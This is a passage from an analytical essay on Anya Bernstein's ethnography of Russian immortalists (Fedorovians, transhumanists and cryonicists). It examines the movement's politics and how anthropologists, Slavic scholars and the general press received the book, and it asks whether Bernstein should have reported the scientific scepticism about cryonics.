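Bernstein's main political claim is that immortalists try to build a community around the one condition everybody shares. She uses the anthropologist Paul Rabinow's term "biosociality", which refers to communities that form around a common biological condition, usually a disease and often a genetic one. Transhumanists extend the idea to everyone by treating ageing as a terminal illness.

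The idea is much older than Rabinow's term. Setnitsky and the philosopher and poet Alexander Gorsky, both early followers of Fedorov, had the slogan "Mortals of all countries, unite!" Bernstein titled a section of her introduction "Mortals of the World, Unite!" The 2012 rally took place in front of the Marx monument, which bears the line that inspired the slogan, "Proletarians of the world, unite!" According to The Nation, a few dozen people attended, with signs such as "Old People Should Live" and "I Want to Be a GMO" (genetically modified organism).

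The comparison with Marx also reveals a difficulty, because mortals have no immortal class to organise against as workers did against employers. The AIDS activists of the 1980s, whom the transhumanists admire, had a similar advantage to the workers. They faced an early death from a disease that most people did not have, and they could direct their anger at particular governments and companies. Bernstein credits them with forcing the development of many new drugs. Ageing is slower and affects officials as well as protesters. A treatment for ageing would also benefit people who had never protested, so each individual has little reason to take part.

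Biosociality does not necessarily make people collectivists either. The American article had already applied the term to cryonicists, who shared a view of mortality as a failure of health but prized self-reliance and the free market. They saw the irony of individualists joining an organisation and joked that you can't freeze yourself. The concept explains why people who share a fear of death might form a group, but not why the Russian group asked for state provision.

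Bernstein met almost no politically engaged immortalists during her fieldwork, she told Kuchinov, who had asked about both new Biocosmists and "evil cryocapitalists". In a year and a half among the transhumanists, she heard nothing concrete about the political system they wanted. She thought this was typical of Russians in their thirties and forties, who tended to regard political movements as pointless. The Fedorovians at least had an outline of a political system, a kind of socialism with a religious goal.

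The transhumanists told Bernstein they were putting politics off because, without research and a movement to support it, everyone now alive would certainly be dead within a hundred years. They said they had to survive first and could think about society later. She saw some logic in this but also found it politically naive. Waiting has consequences, because the people who fund and own a treatment during its development will have a large say in who receives it.

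In 2017, the transhumanists' objection to capitalism was that companies would fail to deliver immortality. They said much less about inequality after someone had delivered it, and their criticism did not amount to a programme. A transhumanist who objected only that companies would fail could drop the objection once a company succeeded, whereas a Fedorovian would still ask who had been left out.

Immortalism is therefore political in a fairly limited sense. The transhumanists try to recruit supporters and make demands of governments, and their claim that all mortals have a common interest is political. But they have not turned it into a plan for how people should live together, as the Biocosmists tried to in the 1920s.

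### Preservation and transformation

Kuchinov suspected that immortalists would preserve an unjust society along with their bodies. He pointed to science fiction in which frozen people wake up under runaway capitalism, with inequality made worse by biotechnology. Transhumanism seemed to him more or less the same everywhere because its "default setting" was the status quo.

Bernstein had heard similar suspicions from other anthropologists, but she said her research did not support them. The immortalists she knew regarded freezing as a temporary measure. They wanted to change themselves as well as survive, and many hoped to remake the whole "mortal" order, including the laws of time and space. For Fedorovians, this change is the transfiguration that accompanies resurrection. Transhumanists look forward to the Singularity, a predicted point when technological progress becomes fast enough to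 transform human existence.

This is a good answer about bodies, but Kuchinov was asking about society. People could stop ageing, or even turn into light, without changing who owns what. If the transhumanists don't imagine a different system, the present one is likely to continue. Bernstein told him that all the immortalists seemed like punks to her, and that disrespect for biological laws was "the height of punk", but she did not claim that most of them were equally rebellious about economics. The Fedorovians can answer Kuchinov more easily, because their demand that everyone be resurrected at the same time rules out a future that only the rich can afford.

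Kuchinov also brought up the literary theorist Fredric Jameson, who thought that in a utopia people's powerful desire for self-preservation would gradually decline. By that standard, immortalism might be a dystopia that makes self-preservation absolute. Bernstein replied that the loss of individual identity was already a central controversy among her subjects, who discussed it openly. She had good evidence, since the founders of NeuroNet welcome a merging of minds that the transhumanists reject. Jameson's standard would therefore give different results for different people in the book.

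Bernstein speaks of immortalisms in the plural, which makes it harder to dismiss all her subjects with an objection that applies only to some. The plural also makes general claims about immortalism harder to support, including her own claim about a politics of mortals. Her evidence for the variety comes from a small part of the world. She told Kuchinov that little is known about immortalism outside the United States, Europe and Russia, and that a Korean or Japanese cryonics movement might be quite different from the known ones.

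## How did reviewers receive the book?

Two reviewers who discussed the book at length noticed that Bernstein left the comparison with the United States mostly in the background. Jon Bialecki, an anthropologist, thought readers could learn something about American transhumanism from the unspoken contrast. Sophie Pinkham, writing for a general magazine, found part of the contrast unconvincing. Bernstein's 2026 curriculum vitae lists ten publications that reviewed the book, including the *Times Literary Supplement* and *Isis*, the journal of the History of Science Society.

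### Anthropologists

Bialecki wrote about the book in Public Books alongside Abou Farman's *On Not Dying: Secular Immortality in the Age of Technoscience* (2020). He had studied a related group, Mormon transhumanists, and McLain (2023) praised his book about them, *Machines for Making Gods*, for relating religious beliefs to wider schools of thought.

Bialecki begins with his own discipline, anthropology, which he thinks "has trouble with the future". Anthropologists learn by taking part in people's lives, and they can do that only in the present. They also tend to expect people to carry old habits into new circumstances, which makes it hard to study a movement that wants a complete break. And they study humanity, which some transhumanists hope to leave behind. Bialecki does not think Bernstein or Farman shows what an anthropology of posthumans would look like, but he does not blame them,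 since there are no posthumans to study. In his view, they make progress by asking where particular ideas of the future came from.

Farman's subjects are Americans, many of them on the edges of Silicon Valley. According to Bialecki, Farman argues that their materialism has produced its own spirituality. In the scientific picture, the universe is billions of years old and has no purpose, while in medicine and law each person has only a short life. Many transhumanists respond by treating everything as information and concluding that the universe is destined to become intelligent. They imagine superintelligent AI, or whole planets turned into computing material, and expect to take part. Bialecki compares secular thinkers' move into territory once held by religion to adverse possession, the legal rule under which someone who occupies neglected land for long enough becomes its owner.

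Bialecki sees a "redemptive edge" in the Russian projects, which would restore the past as well as transform the future. Bernstein's subjects are often openly spiritual and collectivist, while Farman's keep their spirituality hidden and lean towards libertarianism. He also thinks readers can understand each group by contrast with an "other". For Farman's transhumanists this is the secular materialism they came from and want to escape. For Bernstein's subjects it is partly the Orthodox Church but mainly American transhumanism, although nobody in the book puts it that way. Bialecki concludes that people who speak of "transhumanism" in general usually mean the American kind without realising it. Farman makes a similar criticism of his own subjects, who often confuse "American" with "human" when they imagine the future of the species.

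Some of these contrasts may come from the authors' methods, which are very different. Bialecki describes Bernstein as writing "more like a historian", through characters and scenes, and Farman as much more concerned with theory. Langford likewise sees *On Not Dying* as less an ethnography of cryonics than an analysis of secular ideas about death, with little on daily practice at the facilities. Family devotion is easier to see in daily practice than in a philosophical argument, so an ethnographer who spent a year and a half with American cryonicists, as Bernstein did with Russians, might have found more of it.

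An unstated contrast is also hard to check, because Bernstein never has to say which Americans she means or give evidence about them. Bialecki found her argument that Russian transhumanism has native origins compelling, but it fits Cosmism much better than cryonics, which Russians took up after Americans had founded the first companies.

Bernstein thanks both Bialecki and Farman in her acknowledgements, so Bialecki's praise comes from someone who knows her. This is unsurprising because few anthropologists study transhumanism, and it does not affect his arguments.

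Two other anthropologists, Joseph Bristley and Elizabeth Turk, are jointly credited with *Book Reviews* (2020), a four-page item in the *Cambridge Journal of Anthropology*. It covers Bernstein's book and Tomas Matza's *Shock Therapy*, about psychology and well-being in postsocialist Russia. The journal's catalogue entry does not show which reviewer wrote about Bernstein's book.

The book also won the 2020 William A. Douglass Prize in Europeanist Anthropology from the Society for the Anthropology of Europe, part of the American Anthropological Association. The prize is good evidence that anthropologists of Europe valued the research, but weaker evidence for Bernstein's claims about the United States, which lie outside the prize's field.

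### Slavic and religious studies

Colleen McQuillen of the University of Southern California wrote a featured review of the book for *Slavic Review* in March 2021. She knew the subject well, having edited *The Human Reimagined: Posthumanism in Russia* (2018) with Julia Vaingurt. The *Russian Review* also covered the book.

In her footnotes, McQuillen cites Fedorov's treatise on brotherhood and kinship from the collected works edited in the 1990s by Gacheva and Semenova, two of Bernstein's subjects. Scholars therefore study Fedorov using the edition his own followers produced. The Fedorovians may be few and elderly, but they are more important than attendance at their seminars would suggest.

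In Russia, Elena K. Sokolova reviewed the book in *Who in Russia is interested in the future of immortality?* (2021), a four-page review in the journal *Siberian Historical Research*. She cites an American journal's review of the book and Bernstein's earlier work on Buryat Buddhism. Bernstein thanks an Elena Sokolova in her acknowledgements, but both names are common in Russia and this may be a different person. Bernstein also presented her work to Russian audiences in 2021, in talks at the Higher School of Economics in St Petersburg and at the Fedorov Museum-Library.

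The review that Sokolova cites is Sharday Mosurinjohn's, published in the *Journal of the American Academy of Religion* in 2020. Justine Buck Quijada, who like Bernstein studies religion among the Buryats, reviewed the book in *Politics, Religion & Ideology* in 2022. In a passage that the publisher quotes, Quijada praises Bernstein for comparing different viewpoints and so showing "just how intricate the question of what makes us human really is". Quijada therefore saw the variety of immortalisms as a strength.

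Publishers choose such extracts because they are favourable, so readers cannot tell from them whether Quijada had reservations. The endorsements on the same page call for more caution because they are informed opinions rather than independent reviews. Alexei Yurchak, who calls the book "a must-read", had published a dialogue with Bernstein in 2017 about his essay on Lenin, sacredness and the Soviet collapse. Alaina Lemon, who calls it "radiant", is at the University of Michigan, where Bernstein taught from 2010 to 2012. Bernstein thanks several of her endorsers in the acknowledgements.

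### Historians of science and the general press

The history of science journal *Isis* reviewed the book, and two networks of historians who study science in Russia and eastern Europe held an online talk about it in 2021. Bernstein's list of reviews includes none from a journal of science and technology studies, the field that examines how scientific knowledge and society shape each other. That is surprising for a book about laboratories, start-ups and neural interfaces. But the list is incomplete. It omits Quijada's review, so it may also omit one from a journal in that field.

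Kate Brown, a historian in MIT's Program in Science, Technology, and Society, reviewed the book for general readers in the *Times Literary Supplement*. In the extract that Bernstein's publisher uses, Brown says Bernstein combines history with the present to ask how medical engineering is changing the category "human". Brown especially liked the passages on body and mind, which she thought "playfully undermine the understanding of life itself".

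The *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* reviewed the book in Germany. An earlier curriculum vitae, Bernstein (2023), also lists notices in *New Scientist* and *Engineering and Technology*, an interview on BBC Radio 4 and a place among the news site Meduza's top Russia-related books of 2019. The novelist Karl Ove Knausgaard named it one of his cultural highlights in the *Observer* in January 2021. Few university-press ethnographies attract this much attention, and the subject probably helped.

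Pinkham's review in The Nation, published by April 2020, is the most openly political. It opens with the American investor Peter Thiel, who said in 2009 that he stood against taxes, "totalitarian collectives" and the inevitability of death. Pinkham does not consider Thiel's vision utopian, because it concerns only himself. She uses the Russians in Bernstein's book to show that people who want everyone to live can also wish to overcome death. She ends with climate change, arguing that the Cosmists are right that humanity can fight extinction only together, while Thiel dreams of leaving for space and opposes limits on carbon emissions.

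The contrast works well as criticism of Thiel, but it is weak evidence about Americans in general, since he is one billionaire in a movement that also includes left-wing technoprogressives. Pinkham knew that the two countries were not so different, since she objected in the same review that American cryonicists also preserve their relatives.

### Should Bernstein have asked whether it would work?

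Pinkham considers many of the immortalists' projects "ludicrous from a scientific perspective" and observes that Bernstein is not concerned with that. She notes that Bernstein leaves out scientists' deep scepticism about cryonics. Pinkham offers this more as a description of Bernstein's interests than as a complaint, but it raises the question of whether omitting the scepticism was a reasonable method.

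Ethnographers have good reasons to set feasibility aside. Scholars of Buddhism do not usually say whether reincarnation happens, and Bernstein could write about the lama Itigelov's followers without settling how his body had lasted. Sociologists of science follow a similar rule, called symmetry, of explaining true and false beliefs in the same way, because people can have interesting reasons for believing something false. A researcher who considered KrioRus's clients simply misinformed might never have asked why so many of them froze a relative before making plans for themselves.

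Bialecki partly supports this approach. He credits both Bernstein and Farman with resisting the temptation to debate transhumanism before working out which transhumanism they are dealing with. This is a reason to describe the movement first, but it gives no reason to leave the scientists out afterwards.

The scientists' doubts are also part of the world Bernstein was describing, since KrioRus has to find clients even though most scientists expect the procedure to fail. She includes the disapproving priests and frightened neighbours KrioRus has to deal with, and she could have reported the scientists' views in the same way without taking a side.

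Bernstein does discuss scientific uncertainty when it makes death look less definite. She told Kuchinov that the use of brain death as the medical and legal criterion for death, which became the consensus in the 1970s, was a "convenient fiction like all social practices". She added that biologists still cannot agree on a definition of life. If an organism's metabolism and growth can stop and restart, they can no longer be decisive signs that it is alive. Farman makes the related argument that death in American law depends on rights and legal rules as much as on biology.

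Scientists' disputes about the definition of life help the cryonicists argue that their clients are not fully dead, but they do not make revival any more likely, because redefining death does not repair a damaged brain. Readers should also learn that far fewer scientists disagree about cryonics.

Bernstein was therefore right to set feasibility aside, but she should have reported the scientific consensus on cryonics. The omission matters less for the Fedorovians, who do not sell resurrection, than for a company that charges for its services. She could easily have included the consensus, as Pinkham does in half a sentence before returning to what cryonics means to the people who choose it.

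### Bernstein's complaint about her reviewers

Bernstein told Kuchinov that Americans had received the book "with great interest", and that most readers outside Russia had no trouble with its main arguments. She complained that reviewers sometimes presented their own opinions as hers. Two reviews attributed Russian interest in immortality to falling birth rates and high mortality, and another called it a reaction to the "hard" life in Russia. Others connected it with totalitarianism or the environmental crisis.

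She had good reason to object to the first two explanations. Fedorov wrote in the nineteenth century and the Biocosmists in 1922, long before the population decline that followed the Soviet collapse. Hardship doesn't explain much about cryonics either, since cryonics became more popular in the richer United States. Pinkham expects hardship to have the opposite effect on the Fedorovians. Early deaths may still have made some Russians more receptive to an old idea, but reviewers would need to argue for that themselves.

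The environmental explanation is less clear. Bernstein discusses the nineteenth-century fear that the universe would run down, and Lemon says in an endorsement that she connects immortalism to "anxieties about the death of the planet", so a reviewer could reasonably have taken this explanation as part of her argument. Pinkham mostly credits Bernstein with the history of heat death and presents the case about today's climate as her own.

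Bernstein was also uneasy about a reviewer who called Russian immortalism more "spiritual" and "collectivist" than Silicon Valley's. She said she had discussed the difference without using such labels. Bialecki, writing in 2021 or later, drew much the same contrast, although he added that the Russians were not collectivist "in a Soviet way". The "collectivist" label fits the Fedorovians and NeuroNet's founders well, but not the transhumanists who rejected NeuroNet.

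Bernstein recounts with pleasure that, after the BBC interview, a critic of transhumanism told her it turned out to be "quite benign and even… noble" when she put it that way. This may be a compliment to her fairness, but it also shows that a sympathetic account can change someone's opinion of a movement without new evidence about its chances of success.

### Later use of the book

Anthropologists were soon reading Bernstein as part of a larger literature. In November 2019 the journal *American Ethnologist* reprinted her 2015 article in an online collection called "Enchanted Utopia", despite Gacheva's objection to the word "utopia". Bialecki noted a third book on the subject, Jenny Huberman's *Transhumanism: From Ancestors to Avatars* (2021), which approaches transhumanism through ideas earlier anthropologists developed to study small non-Western societies. Kinship was among anthropology's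 first topics, so Huberman's approach has something in common with Bernstein's reading of Fedorov.

Kinship is also the subject of a forthcoming special issue of the journal *Social Analysis*, for which Bernstein and Eriksen wrote the introduction. The issue followed a 2023 workshop at Bergen on dying and kinship in an age of technology, where Bernstein spoke about resurrection in Fedorov's philosophy. A direct comparison of Russian and American families would help answer Pinkham's objection.

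A further article, "Mammoth 2.0", scheduled for autumn 2026 in the journal *HAU*, extends Bernstein's interest in time and resurrection from people to extinct animals. These are her own projects, so they show how she has developed the book's ideas, but not how widely other scholars have adopted them. The 2024 interview by Denis Sivkov, a researcher at the Center for Cosmism Studies in Moscow, is a small example of outside interest.
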